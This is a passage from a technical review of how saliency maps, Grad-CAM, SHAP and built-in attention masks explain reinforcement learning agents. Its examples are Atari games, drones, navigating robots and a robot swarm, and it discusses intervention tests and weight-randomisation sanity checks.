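The enlarged heat map spreads 196 values over 16,384 pixels. Each value depends on a patch of 22 by 22 pixels, and neighbouring patches overlap, so away from the borders every pixel lies inside four to nine of them. If a cell is red, the relevant detail is somewhere in its patch, but the map cannot show where. A 5-by-5-pixel LED fills about 5 per cent of a patch, and the rest may contain the robot's body, the floor or the edge of a landmark.

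Enlarging the grid can also shift highlights at the sides of the picture outward by six to eight pixels. The centres of the outermost patches lie about 11 pixels from the left edge of the frame and 13 from the right, but software that stretches the 14 columns evenly over 128 pixels draws them about 5 pixels from each edge.

A map of this kind can distinguish the upper half of the image from the lower, or a landmark on the left from a robot on the right, but it is too coarse to show that a robot's LED matters and its body does not.

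### Grad-CAM on drones and Atari agents

One of the better early tests used a simulated drone. In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (2018), Luo, Green and colleagues trained policies to collect cubes by steering the drone left, forward or right. They compared three policies that they knew to differ. The first almost always collected every cube. The second had trained so briefly that it chose all three actions about equally often, whatever was in view. The third was faulty and collected cubes in front and to the right but avoided those on the left.

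The heat maps differed too. In a frame where the good policy strongly favoured turning right, the nearest cube was brightest and the next cube second. The faulty policy's maps emphasised the horizon, with light and dark reversed compared with the good policy's maps, which Luo and colleagues called odd and left unexplained. Comparing policies with a known difference is a better test than reading one agent's maps alone, but they printed only a few frames per policy, and counting actions would have shown that the faulty one never turned left. They traced the fault to a learning rate that was too high, which had let the policy settle on its early successes. They found this with the help of a different technique, which generates an image that triggers a given action.

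Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied Grad-CAM to game-playing agents. They use "rationalization" to mean a post hoc explanation that justifies an action once the agent has chosen it, without the everyday suggestion of a reason invented to hide the real one. They value such explanations partly because people are more likely to trust an agent whose decisions come with visual evidence. Nie also writes of visual policy rationalizations and of using Grad-CAM to rationalize a network's decisions.

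This definition doesn't require the explanation to be faithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, greater trust is a sign of plausibility. But Weitkamp and colleagues also conclude that their maps mark the regions that led to the action. That is a claim about faithfulness, and they leave a quantitative evaluation to future work.

Their agents were actor-critic networks, in which the actor gives each action a score and the critic estimates how much reward to expect. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Weitkamp and colleagues took gradients of the score, whereas Luo and colleagues had used the probability. The gradient of a probability shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. With two actions, the probability *p* of one changes at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*) as its score rises, which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. The raw score avoids this problem and is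 more like a Q-value, though like a Q-value it reflects what makes an action look good, not what makes it look better than the alternatives.

In the last step of Grad-CAM, they replaced the function that sets negative totals to zero with the exponential linear unit (ELU), which squeezes them into the range between −1 and 0. Their reason was the "dying ReLU" effect, in which a rectified unit gets stuck at zero. That is a problem during training, so it is hard to see why it should matter for a heat map, which is not trained. They give the map's range as 0 to 1, and fitting negative values into that range shifts the whole scale, so a cell with no influence can receive some colour.

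For Pong and BeamRider, the researchers compared a fully trained agent with a half-trained one. To avoid favouring either agent's habits, one researcher played an episode of each game by hand, and both agents processed those frames.

| Game | Training frames, half / full | Mean score, half / full |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 500,000 / at least 40 million | 14.99 / 21.00 |
| BeamRider | 20 million / at least 40 million | 1,597 / 4,659 |
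| Seaquest | no half-trained agent reported | – / 1,749 |

In Pong, the half-trained agent's maps followed the ball. The fully trained agent had found a shot that won every point, and afterwards it retreated to a corner and didn't react to the ball for most of the rally. In BeamRider, the fully trained agent's maps marked approaching enemies more strongly than the half-trained agent's did. Both contrasts are plausible, and because the two agents' maps were made from the same frames, they cannot differ only because the agents visited different situations.

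In BeamRider, the player gets three torpedoes meant for the boss at the end of a sector, but both agents studied by Weitkamp and colleagues used them up as soon as a level began. The researchers recorded 300 frames with the torpedoes deliberately left unused. The fully trained agent chose an action that fires a torpedo in 219 of these frames, and the Grad-CAM map concentrated on the torpedo icons in the corner of the screen. The researchers concluded that the agents had not learned to use torpedoes properly, which the 219 choices support even without the map. The map adds the hypothesis that the icons trigger these choices, which one could test by erasing them. However, the icons stayed bright even when the agent chose an action that fires no torpedo, which is awkward for a method that is supposed to explain one action at a time.

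In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine and has to surface for oxygen. The agent never learned to surface and died when its oxygen ran out. The Grad-CAM map did not mark the oxygen bar, even just before the end. Weitkamp and colleagues took this as a possible sign that the agent had never connected the empty bar with the end of the game.

A year later, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro found reason to doubt that kind of inference in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). Grad-CAM failed to show the oxygen bar in their Seaquest agents too. But guided backpropagation, a relative of the deconvnet that traces positive gradients back to the pixels, marked the bar in one agent that had not learned to surface. The marks appeared in the part of the network that estimates how good a situation is regardless of the action. Guided backpropagation has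 also been criticized, and this was a different agent, so the result doesn't refute the earlier reading, but it shows that an unmarked oxygen bar has several possible explanations. The agent may have ignored the bar, Grad-CAM may have missed it, or the bar may have affected only the agent's estimate of future reward. Weitkamp and colleagues could not have detected the last case, because they looked only at the actor, not the critic.

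Rosynski and colleagues tested several visualisation methods on four kinds of agent, mainly to find out whether the pictures help with debugging. Their best examples came from guided backpropagation. One network scored 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest despite two programming errors, so the errors were not apparent from its score, but the gradients in one part of it looked chaotic. They found that a layer was wrongly connected and that two parts of the network were joined incorrectly. A picture is useful for debugging even if it is only roughly faithful, because the programmer can confirm the fault in the code.

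The findings for Grad-CAM were mixed. A variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation produced readable maps after 325 episodes, while the rewards showed no learning until about episode 1,500. But the variant highlighted nothing once the agent was fully trained and playing well. Someone who judged the network by these maps alone would have concluded that it had got worse.

Rosynski and colleagues' most important result is that they found no visible relationship between the Grad-CAM map and the agent's chosen action, although Grad-CAM differs from reconstruction in linking its map to a particular action. They had expected the map to emphasise the fish that the agent was attacking or fleeing. They suggest that averaging may have blurred the difference between features the agent only recognises and features that determine its action. They judged the maps by eye, so they may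 have missed a difference that measurement would detect, but the swarm maps depend on the same kind of visual judgement.

They also got their clearest maps from the first convolutional layer, while later layers gave less accurate positions. In the swarm controller, the first layer would give a 63 by 63 grid, with each cell based on only 4 by 4 pixels. Nie's maps use the last layer, where the features are more complex and the positions are vaguer.

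All three groups found maps that looked inverted. Luo and colleagues saw reversed colours in their faulty policy. Weitkamp and colleagues' Pong maps lightly covered the whole field except the ball. Rosynski and colleagues often saw inversions, especially in poorly trained agents and in the later layers. Grad-CAM can produce such a map when the feature maps that respond to an object get negative weights and those that respond to the background get positive ones, because the last step then removes the object and keeps the background. The inverted map may be correct, because an object can lower an action's score.

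The problem is how people interpret these maps. Weitkamp and colleagues suggested that the agent might be calculating trajectories or looking for safe places when BeamRider maps highlighted the space beside the enemies. When Seaquest maps looked random, they suggested that the agent might be indifferent between actions. Each suggestion is reasonable, but if marks on an enemy, beside an enemy or scattered across the screen can all be explained sensibly, hardly any map could count against the method.

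### Three reward settings for the swarm

Nie used Grad-CAM to compare swarms trained with different rewards. The thesis lists these values:

| Setting | Reaching the destination | More landmark pixels | More fellow-robot LED pixels | Coming too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 5 | −5 |

Nie tested the trained controllers for 50 episodes each, and also described the formation of the swarm under the best controller from each setting.

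| Setting | Arrivals | Collisions | What the heat maps marked | Formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | most | low | boundaries between objects, especially between landmark and sky | a chain moving in a clockwise circle |
| B | fewest | most | LEDs of fellow robots, or the horizon if no robot was in view | one group travelling together |
| C | in between | fewest | the lower part of the image | widely spread, each robot more independent |

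Nie argues that the heat maps and the formations reflect the same important information, seen from inside one robot in the maps and from above the field in the formations. Under setting B, robots that respond to each other's LEDs could be expected to bunch together. Under setting C, robots that respond to the lower part of the image, where close objects appear, could be expected to keep apart. The formations are the study's strongest evidence for the maps because they come from the robots' behavior, not from another picture of the network.

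However, the thesis is inconsistent about what the settings reward. According to the text, A gives robots more for seeing their landmark and B gives them more for seeing fellow robots. In the table, the reward for seeing fellow robots is 5 in all three settings, and B has the larger landmark reward. A single misprint is unlikely, since the thesis gives the same values for A and B twice and also repeats its descriptions of them. But the tables do contain at least one apparent mistake, because the third setting in the earlier list, which should discourage collisions, has exactly the same values as the first.

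The conflict would disappear if the first three columns actually stood for the landmark, fellow robots and the destination, in that order. Every setting would then give 5 for reaching the destination. Setting A would raise only the landmark reward, B only the reward for fellow robots, and C only the collision penalty. That design would be sensible and would fit the descriptions in the text, but this reading is a conjecture that nothing in the thesis confirms.

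If the text is right, the heat maps match the rewards, with landmarks prominent in A and LEDs in B. If the table is right, setting B rewards landmark pixels five times as much as setting A does, yet B's maps mark LEDs and A's mark landmarks. That mismatch would remove one reason for believing the maps, but it wouldn't prove them unfaithful, because a policy need not rely on whatever brings the largest listed reward. The agreement between maps and formations doesn't depend on the table.

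### Whether the maps and the formations agree

Setting A, which performed best, fits Nie's argument least well. Nie writes that most robots in the chain follow the robots in front of them, but the heat maps highlight the edges of landmarks rather than LEDs. If the robots do follow each other, the maps fail to show the signal that guides them. The robots may instead steer by the landmarks and form a chain only because all 36 take the same route around the same obstacles. In that case, the maps could be right and the description of the behaviour misleading. Snapshots are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

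The agreement is closer for B and C, but it has a simpler explanation. The formation determines what the cameras see. Robots that travel as a group have many LEDs in view, so a method that marked any small bright object would mark more LEDs under B than under C, even if the three networks worked in the same way. It would help to run one set of frames through all three controllers, a precaution that Weitkamp and colleagues took with their Atari agents. If B's maps still marked mainly LEDs and A's still marked mainly landmarks, the difference would have to come from the networks.

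A heat map is a weighted sum of feature maps, so it tends to be bright wherever the feature maps are strongly active. Nie trained these feature maps with a reconstruction loss, so they also help redraw the image. At λ = 0.5, the reconstructions preserved the edges of landmarks and LEDs, which the heat maps of A and B mark. Those edges might therefore be bright even if they mattered only a little to the Q-value, which makes brightness weaker evidence of importance. This cannot by itself explain why the three settings differ, because λ was the same in all of them.

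The sample is also very small. Nie shows three heat maps per setting and does not explain how they were chosen, although 50 episodes of up to 3,000 steps with 36 robots can produce 5.4 million camera observations. One could instead calculate the share of heat that falls on landmarks, LEDs and everything else over many frames in each setting.

Several controllers per setting would also be needed, because training runs with identical rewards can produce different behaviour. The setting A swarm moved clockwise, but the controller that Nie later selected for the grey-square test, trained with the same listed rewards, circled anticlockwise. Runs that differ in direction may also differ in their heat maps.

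### Causes that the heat map leaves out

Nie had thought that the robots avoided collisions using their infrared sensors, but inferred from the bright lower part of the image in the setting C maps that the camera can do this too. That may be true, since the camera can show an obstacle well before it comes within the sensors' one-metre range. But the infrared distances bypass the feature maps, so the heat map doesn't show their contribution to the Q-value. If the colour scale makes the hottest cell red in every picture, the lower part of the image would look equally important whether the camera contributed a lot or almost nothing. To measure the sensors' contribution, one could fix their readings at the maximum distance, as if nothing were nearby, and count the extra collisions.

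He and colleagues faced the same difficulty with a drone whose controller receives a depth image and six numbers, including the drone's speed and the angle to its goal. They replaced the gradients with SHAP values. SHAP takes the difference between the network's output and its output for a reference input, then divides that difference among the inputs according to how much each one adds when combined with the others. For the image, the SHAP values weight the feature maps, much as the gradients do in Grad-CAM. The six numbers also get SHAP values, which He and colleagues turn into short written explanations.

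At the start of one flight, the drone slowed down and turned right. The explanation attributed both actions mainly to the angle to the goal, and no heat map could have shown this. Over 20 flights with 2,858 time steps, that angle was also the most important input for steering. The same method could assign values to the swarm robots' eight infrared distances and their destination. Its results depend on the choice of reference input, and He and colleagues used a view without obstacles. They admit that some of their explanations still made no sense.

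SHAP soon became common in this field. A review by Wells and Bednarz of 25 papers from 2017 to 2019 had not covered it, but Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022) found it in many of the recent papers they examined in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*. Hickling and colleagues also report that Wells and Bednarz were disappointed by how little testing the 25 papers contained. The first Grad-CAM studies of agents date from the same years.

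The swarm maps also combine the two camera frames, because the first convolutional layer mixes them. A bright region may therefore have mattered in the older frame, the newer one or the change between them. Nie assumes that the controller observes the movement of objects because it receives two frames, but receiving both doesn't show that it uses them to detect movement. In Breakout, the maps that Rosynski and colleagues made from four stacked frames showed a trail of the ball's earlier positions, but the ball moves quickly and they used the finer grid of the first layer. Between two successive frames from a swarm robot, most objects shift very little compared with a patch of 22 pixels, so both positions would usually fall within the same bright area. A more direct test of whether the controller uses movement would be to feed it the same frame twice and record how its Q-values change.

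## Two alternatives: treating the pictures as hypotheses, and building attention into the network

The recurring remedy for doubts about the swarm heat maps is to change something in the simulator or the input and measure the effect on the robots' behavior or the Q-values. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) ask for such a test whenever someone explains an agent with a saliency map, which is any picture that marks the parts of an input said to matter for an output. In their view, a saliency map can suggest a hypothesis about an agent but cannot establish it. Other researchers instead change the network so that it must use the map to calculate its output.

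### What people infer from saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All 46 were about Atari games and treated the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also explained the agent's behaviour. For example, one claim about the racing game Enduro was that the agent recognises dawn from the colours of the sky and gets ready for the next race.

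Only three claims came with further evidence. Two were from Annasamy and Sycara's altered versions of Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. The third was about a Seaquest agent that seemed not to have learned about its oxygen supply. The researchers ran it several more times and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

Atrey and colleagues object that the other explanations are subjective, because a saliency map doesn't measure anything like "aiming", so each viewer has to supply a measure. They also consider some of the claims unfalsifiable, such as the statement that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. No obvious experiment could show that the agent had not "misunderstood" the diver. But part of the claim becomes testable if it is reworded to say that the agent responds to divers and enemies in the same way. One could then replace divers with enemies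 in otherwise identical scenes and compare the agent's responses.

They also worry that people expect a network to learn a game the way people do, by sorting what they see into objects and working out how these affect each other. People then describe a highlighted patch that overlaps a ball as "the ball", although the network may be responding to an edge, a colour or a position on the screen.

Nie follows the common pattern in reading the swarm maps and infers from the bright LEDs that the controller attends to fellow robots. The formations support this reading, but Nie did not change the LEDs to test whether the formation would change too.

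### Turning a picture into a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues propose a template for such claims:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

Their first example comes from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A ball that gets through a gap in the wall can bounce around behind it and destroy many bricks, and a popular explanation of trained agents' behaviour is that they aim for such tunnels. In the template, the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards that tunnel. Each part can be wrong separately, since the bricks may be salient for another reason, or the agent may recognise a tunnel without aiming at it.

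The game draws its internal state, such as the positions of the ball and bricks, as pixels, and the network turns the pixels into an action. An experimenter can test a claim by changing either the state or the pixels. Many saliency methods change the pixels directly, for instance by blurring a small region, which can create an image that the game would never draw. The network never trained on such images, so its response to them may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Atrey and colleagues prefer to change the state and let the game draw the result. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets an experimenter set this state.

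They distinguish three kinds of intervention. The swarm examples in the last column apply the same distinctions to the round-trip task.

| Intervention | What changes | Example from Atrey and colleagues | Swarm example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | the pixels, but neither the game's state nor the concepts of interest | adding noise that people cannot see but that alters the network's output | adding such noise to a camera frame |
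| Semantics-preserving | the pixels and the state, but not the concepts of interest | reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry | mirroring the arena and every robot in it |
| Fat-hand | the pixels, the state and, unintentionally, the concepts of interest | teleporting the player to a new position | moving a neighbour so close that the infrared sensors respond as well |

A fat-hand intervention changes more than one variable at once. Moving a neighbour closer to a robot, for example, both enlarges the neighbour's LED in the image and shortens the infrared distance, so either change could be the cause if the robot swerves. Mirroring the arena avoids this problem, because a controller that has learned a general steering rule should swap left and right. A controller from a swarm that always circles in one direction might fail this test, since it may have learned a rule that works on only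 one side.

### Three tests on Breakout and Amidar

The agents in these tests were actor-critic networks, not deep Q-networks. Atrey and colleagues made three kinds of saliency map for each:

- a Jacobian map, which uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel;
- a perturbation map, which blurs one small region at a time and measures how much the policy changes;
- an object map, which hides a whole object and measures the change in the output.

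They did not test Grad-CAM, so their numbers are not direct evidence about the swarm maps. But Nie makes the same kind of inference, from highlighted objects to what the controller has learned.

The map for one Breakout frame was bright around a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, along with the tunnel. They reasoned that if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the map should be about as bright around the tunnel in its new position. The brightness fell when the bricks moved left and rose when they moved right. The paddle had been on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the map still did not reproduce the original pattern. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on location and that the tunnel alone could not account for it.

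This is good evidence against a general tunnel detector. But the experiment measured only the map, not whether the agent aimed at the moved tunnels, so the last part of the claim remained untested.

**The score in Amidar.** Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player. Atrey and colleagues hypothesised that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in a familiar route. They changed the displayed score in four ways:

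- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps;
- changing it to a random number between 1 and 200 at similar intervals;
- fixing it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step.

Over 50 samples of 1,000 time steps, the interventions changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score stayed close to what it was without them. Atrey and colleagues concluded that similar maps can accompany quite different behaviour. For the object maps, the four correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. They write that only one was statistically significant, but their table gives very small p-values for three. This makes little difference to the argument, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8 per cent of the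 variation.

The test also supported the maps in one respect. Changing the displayed score changed how the agent played, so the maps correctly marked the score as relevant. But they did not show how the agent used the score, or how badly it would play when the score was wrong.

Atrey and colleagues thought enemies in Amidar looked brighter when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to attend to nearby enemies. They recorded the distance and brightness of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer or farther away. In the object maps, moving an enemy had almost no effect on its brightness, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039, so their impression had apparently come from a few memorable frames.

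Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between distance and brightness for the perturbation maps, but their table contains correlations between −0.191 and −0.320 for the unaltered game, so closer enemies did tend to be somewhat brighter. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the relationship mostly disappeared, remaining weakly for the enemy with the largest sample (−0.126, p = 0.01). These results suggest that distance had at most a small effect on brightness. As in the Breakout test, the experiment did not measure whether the agent avoided the enemies.

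All three tests compare a map with a human idea, such as a tunnel or a nearby enemy, rather than with the network's computation. Suppose the Breakout agent treated tunnels on the left and right differently because it had mostly seen them on one side. A perfectly faithful map would then change when the tunnel moved, as the real maps did, and the mistake would be in the viewer's explanation. Atrey and colleagues therefore have good reason to warn against explaining behaviour from maps alone, but their tests do not prove the maps unfaithful.

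### A test for the swarm's LEDs

Nie's claim about reward setting B, under which the heat maps marked fellow robots' LEDs and the swarm travelled as a group, fits the template well:

{LEDs of fellow robots} are salient ⟹ the controller has learned {to recognise robots with the same destination by the colour of their LEDs} resulting in {steering towards those robots}

A suitable test would change the colour of one LED in the simulator and nothing else. Suppose a robot is heading for the yellow landmark, and a companion with the same destination is ahead on its left with its LED glowing blue. The experimenter records the six Q-values, changes the companion's LED to yellow in both input frames, and records them again. If the claim is right, the Q-values for turning left should fall relative to the others. The experiment should cover many scenes, with companions on each side and with each destination.

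The robot is looking for a yellow landmark, so it might turn towards a yellow LED because the LED resembles its goal, which would hide the effect of losing the blue one. A third condition, with the LED switched off, would help to separate the two explanations. Its drawback is that training included no dark LEDs, but a fall in the Q-values under both changes would be strong evidence for the claim.

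The experimenter could then swap the LED colours of the whole swarm. Robots that follow LEDs should start joining companions going the other way, and the group should break up. If it stayed together, the robots would probably be following the bodies of their companions or the landmarks. The experimenter could also compare the heat maps across conditions. If the LED's colour strongly affected the Q-values but the LED appeared equally bright on every map, the maps would highlight the right object without showing which of its features the controller used.

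The swarm controller suits this kind of test because it has no memory beyond its two input frames. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions work badly on recurrent networks because these networks carry information from one step to the next, so an earlier change can affect later measurements.

### Networks that use their own maps

The alternative is to give the network an attention mechanism, which calculates a weight for each part of the input and uses it to strengthen some parts and weaken others. Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, did this for image classifiers, training the map and the classifier together. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to Atari agents. Their network calculates a mask *M* with one value between 0 and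 1 for each cell of its feature maps *F*, and then multiplies the two:

*F′*(*i*, *j*) = *F*(*i*, *j*) · *M*(*i*, *j*)

Only the masked features *F′* go on to the output. If a cell's feature value is 5, it passes on 4 when its mask value is 0.8 and 0.5 when its mask value is 0.1. The network has one mask for choosing the action and another for estimating future reward. Deleting either mask changes the network's calculation, unlike deleting a Grad-CAM map, which leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

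To test whether the masks mattered, Itaya and colleagues inverted the action mask, replacing every *M* with 1 − *M*. The table gives mean scores over 100 episodes.

| Game | No masks | Both masks | Both masks, action mask inverted | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 662.0 | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,573 | 5,314 | 194 | 248 |
| Space Invaders | 18,532 | 19,213 | 420 | 142 |
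| BeamRider | 28,341 | 27,671 | 2,064 | 357 |
| Fishing Derby | 32.1 | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 |
| Seaquest | 2,728 | 6,702 | 281 | 83 |

The masks did little harm to performance and sometimes improved it. The large gain in Seaquest came from an agent that had learned to surface for oxygen, but each score is from the best of five training runs, so luck may have contributed.

Inverting the mask is too drastic a test to confirm that the mask marks useful areas. It ruined every agent's performance, which Itaya and colleagues take as confirmation. But if the mask is 0.9 over most of the screen, inverting it cuts most features to a ninth of their usual strength, and a network that never trained on such weak signals could fail regardless of where the important objects are. A gentler test would replace the mask with its average or shift it sideways, which would change the marked places but keep the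 overall strength roughly the same.

Two smaller experiments come closer to what Atrey and colleagues recommend. Itaya and colleagues drew a fish back into the Seaquest image just after the agent had destroyed it. The masks marked the new fish, and the agent attacked it. They also drew a full oxygen gauge into the image while the submarine was running low. The action mask immediately stopped marking the gauge, and the submarine, which had been rising, turned back down after two more of the frames shown. These experiments are better evidence than the inversion test because they link a particular object to a particular change in behaviour, but the researchers show only one example of each.

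### An attention map for a deep Q-network

*Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch* (Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues, 2022) studies a robot much more like those in the swarm. The robot chooses between driving forward, turning left and turning right, using a camera image and the angle and distance to its next sub-goal, which a route planner supplies. The network turns the angle and distance into extra feature maps and adds them to the convolutional layers, whereas Nie's controller takes in the destination only after the convolutions.

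Despite the shared name, this attention map is not part of the robot's computation. An attention branch needs correct answers to learn from, and reinforcement learning provides only rewards. Maruyama and colleagues therefore trained the deep Q-network first, froze it, and attached a branch to its convolutional layers, which they trained to predict the network's chosen action. The map does not affect the Q-values, so removing the branch would leave every action the same. The map is a post hoc explanation, and strictly speaking it explains the branch, which may predict the right action from different features than the network uses.

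The branch ends in three feature maps, one per action, and makes its prediction from the average of each map. This resembles class activation mapping, so each map could show which places support its action. But Maruyama and colleagues average the three maps into a single picture, which doesn't show which action each place supports.

They report several findings:

- **Maps for each action.** Averaged over many images, the map was bright in front of the robot when it drove forward and on the corresponding side when it turned. VisualBackProp, an older method that merges feature maps from every convolutional layer, produced maps with a bright centre for all three actions. The input images also differed between actions, however, so part of the contrast may come from where the furniture stood.
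- **Different sub-goals.** With the same image, an angle to the right made furniture on the right brighter, and an angle to the left did the same on the left. Nie reports no such check for the swarm maps.
- **Deletion and insertion.** The researchers removed the brightest regions from the image step by step and measured how quickly the predictions got worse. They also started without these regions and added them back. Their map did better than VisualBackProp and random regions on both measures.

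The sub-goal result shows that the branch takes the destination into account, but its meaning is less clear. Maruyama and colleagues suggest that the robot checks for obstacles in the direction it is about to go. But furniture on the right is normally a reason not to turn right, and a single attention map cannot show whether the furniture counted for or against the action. The deletion and insertion tests have a more basic limitation. They measured how often the attention branch matched the deep Q-network's action, so they mainly show that the map is faithful to the branch. One could test whether the map is faithful to the robot's policy by deleting the same regions and recording how the Q-values change.

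In simulation, the robot reached its goal in at least 45 of 50 trials with each type of input. In a real room, it succeeded in 1 of 10 trials with ordinary colour images and in 8 of 10 with images that label each region as furniture, wall or floor. Maruyama and colleagues used the labelled images for their maps. These maps are easier to read because the network receives no shadows or textures that might influence it, but they don't show how well the method would work on raw colour images like the swarm's.

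### Whether attention measures influence

Even when a mask really is part of the computation, a high weight need not mean a large influence. Suppose a Q-value is the sum of three numbers, each of which is a feature value multiplied by its mask value and by a weight in the output layer:

| Cell | Feature | Mask | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 |
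| LED | 5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Horizon | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A picture of the mask would show a bright landmark, a bright horizon and a dim LED, yet the LED contributes almost all of the Q-value. The mask is only one of three factors, and training can compensate for a low mask value with a large feature or a large output weight. Some networks also have several attention heads, each with its own map. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) criticises these networks because their heads can give inconsistent impressions of what matters, and proposes a single mask instead. A single mask removes that inconsistency, but it can still be dim where the contribution to the Q-value is large, as in the table.

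The best reply is that built-in attention limits what can reach the output. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) makes attention an explicit bottleneck, so the agent acts on summaries of the image that its attention has selected. If a region has zero weight, its content cannot be in the summary. This is a stronger guarantee than Grad-CAM offers, but it applies fully only at zero, and the usual attention formulas produce small weights rather than zeros. Information can also reach the output through the attention map itself. An enemy in a dark region of the map can cause attention to shift elsewhere, and so affect the action without ever being bright.

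The same paper also points out that methods that blur or cover parts of the image cannot reveal a decision that depends on something being absent, whereas an attention map can mark an empty space. In Space Invaders, the agent's attention appeared to rest on two empty areas beside the ship, and the agent moved away when a bullet entered one of them. Bullets entering these areas may trigger the move, which would be easy to test by placing bullets just inside and just outside them. But this is one of nine attention-based claims in the survey by Atrey and colleagues, and none of the nine came with further evidence, so building the map into the network had not made people more careful about interpreting it.

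A mask would be easy to add to the swarm controller. The network could multiply its last 32 feature maps by one 14 by 14 mask before the fully connected layer. The mask calculation would have to include the destination, and the infrared distances would still bypass the mask.

### Attention between robots

In some swarm controllers, attention applies to whole neighbours instead of patches of an image, so each weight belongs to one robot.

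Batra and colleagues, whose quadrotor controller uses attention weights, tested them in a small scene where two teams of two drones had to swap places. At one moment, a drone gave a weight of 0.61 to the neighbour on a collision course with it. An equal split would have given each of its three neighbours a third. When the researchers set the relative velocities of all neighbours to zero in the controller's input, the weights became much more even. This shows that velocity affects the weights, at least at that moment. It does not show that the weights determine how the drone steers, because the researchers did not change a weight and measure the resulting action.

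*Collective Behavior Clone with Visual Attention via Neural Interaction Graph Prediction* (2025) could check its learned weights against a known grouping, because three robots moved as a group while two others wandered at random. The weights were larger within the group and smaller for the two wanderers. The researchers also trained a visual attention network to pick out the robots to interact with in camera images, and ran the system on real robots. The controller responds to the neighbours that this network selects.

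A more recent swarm study, *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026), relates the attention that robots give their neighbours to distance, time to collision and similar quantities. It does this with a second model that predicts the attention weights and accounts for about 62 per cent of their variation. The study describes the results as associations and states that they do not establish causal effects on the swarm's performance.

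### What post hoc maps are still good for

Defenders of post hoc maps can accept most of these criticisms and still use the maps for debugging, which requires only a hint about where to look. Rosynski and colleagues had an agent that failed to learn, and gradient pictures showed that signals reached only its first three layers. They replaced the layers above, and the agent began learning immediately. Another picture showed that they had stacked the input frames incorrectly.

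*Learning Vision-based Flight in Drone Swarms by Imitation* (2019) includes a gradient-based heat map for a network that steers a drone from camera images. The map showed that the network was locating the other drone but also gave some importance to visual clutter, such as the control room in the background. A developer could take this as a warning that the drone might fly differently in another building, and test it there.

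Post hoc maps also work on agents that already exist. Adding attention to a trained controller usually means training a new one, which may behave differently, as Nie's swarms did even with the same listed rewards. The attention maps would then describe the new controller and be little help in finding out why the original swarm keeps running into an obstacle.

The debugging defence has limits. A false alarm wastes some of a programmer's time, but a fault that the map doesn't show may go unnoticed, so a sensible-looking map does not prove that the controller is sound. The defence also does not cover Nie's conclusion that Grad-CAM can rationalise the network's decisions, because a map that is merely useful for finding faults cannot support a claim about why a robot turned left.

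## Do the pictures depend on what the network learned?

Replacing a trained controller's weights with random numbers erases everything it has learned, and the robots no longer steer from landmark to landmark. A picture that explains the learned policy should change too. If it still marks the landmark, the mark probably comes from something the trained and random networks share, such as the camera image or the arrangement of the layers. Researchers disagree about how much this check proves. On image classifiers, it gave different results for Grad-CAM and two closely related methods, but critics reply that the result depends on the images and the similarity measure.

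### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this parameter randomisation test in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomised the output layer's weights and made a new map, then repeated this for each layer below until no trained weights remained. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained.

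Suppose a model with two inputs has the output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the explanation is the gradient, (*w*₁, *w*₂). With trained weights of 3 and 0, only the first input affects the output. Replacing them with random weights of −1 and 2 makes both inputs matter, and the explanation changes from (3, 0) to (−1, 2). A method that gave the same explanation for both sets could not be describing the weights.

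The largest network in the study was Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. The researchers randomised it in 17 stages. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | How it makes the picture | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | rate of change of the output with each pixel | changes |
| Grad-CAM | weighted sum of feature maps | changes |
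| Guided backpropagation | gradient with negative signals removed on the way back | almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | almost none |
| Gradient times input | gradient multiplied by the pixel values | looks similar, but the signs change |

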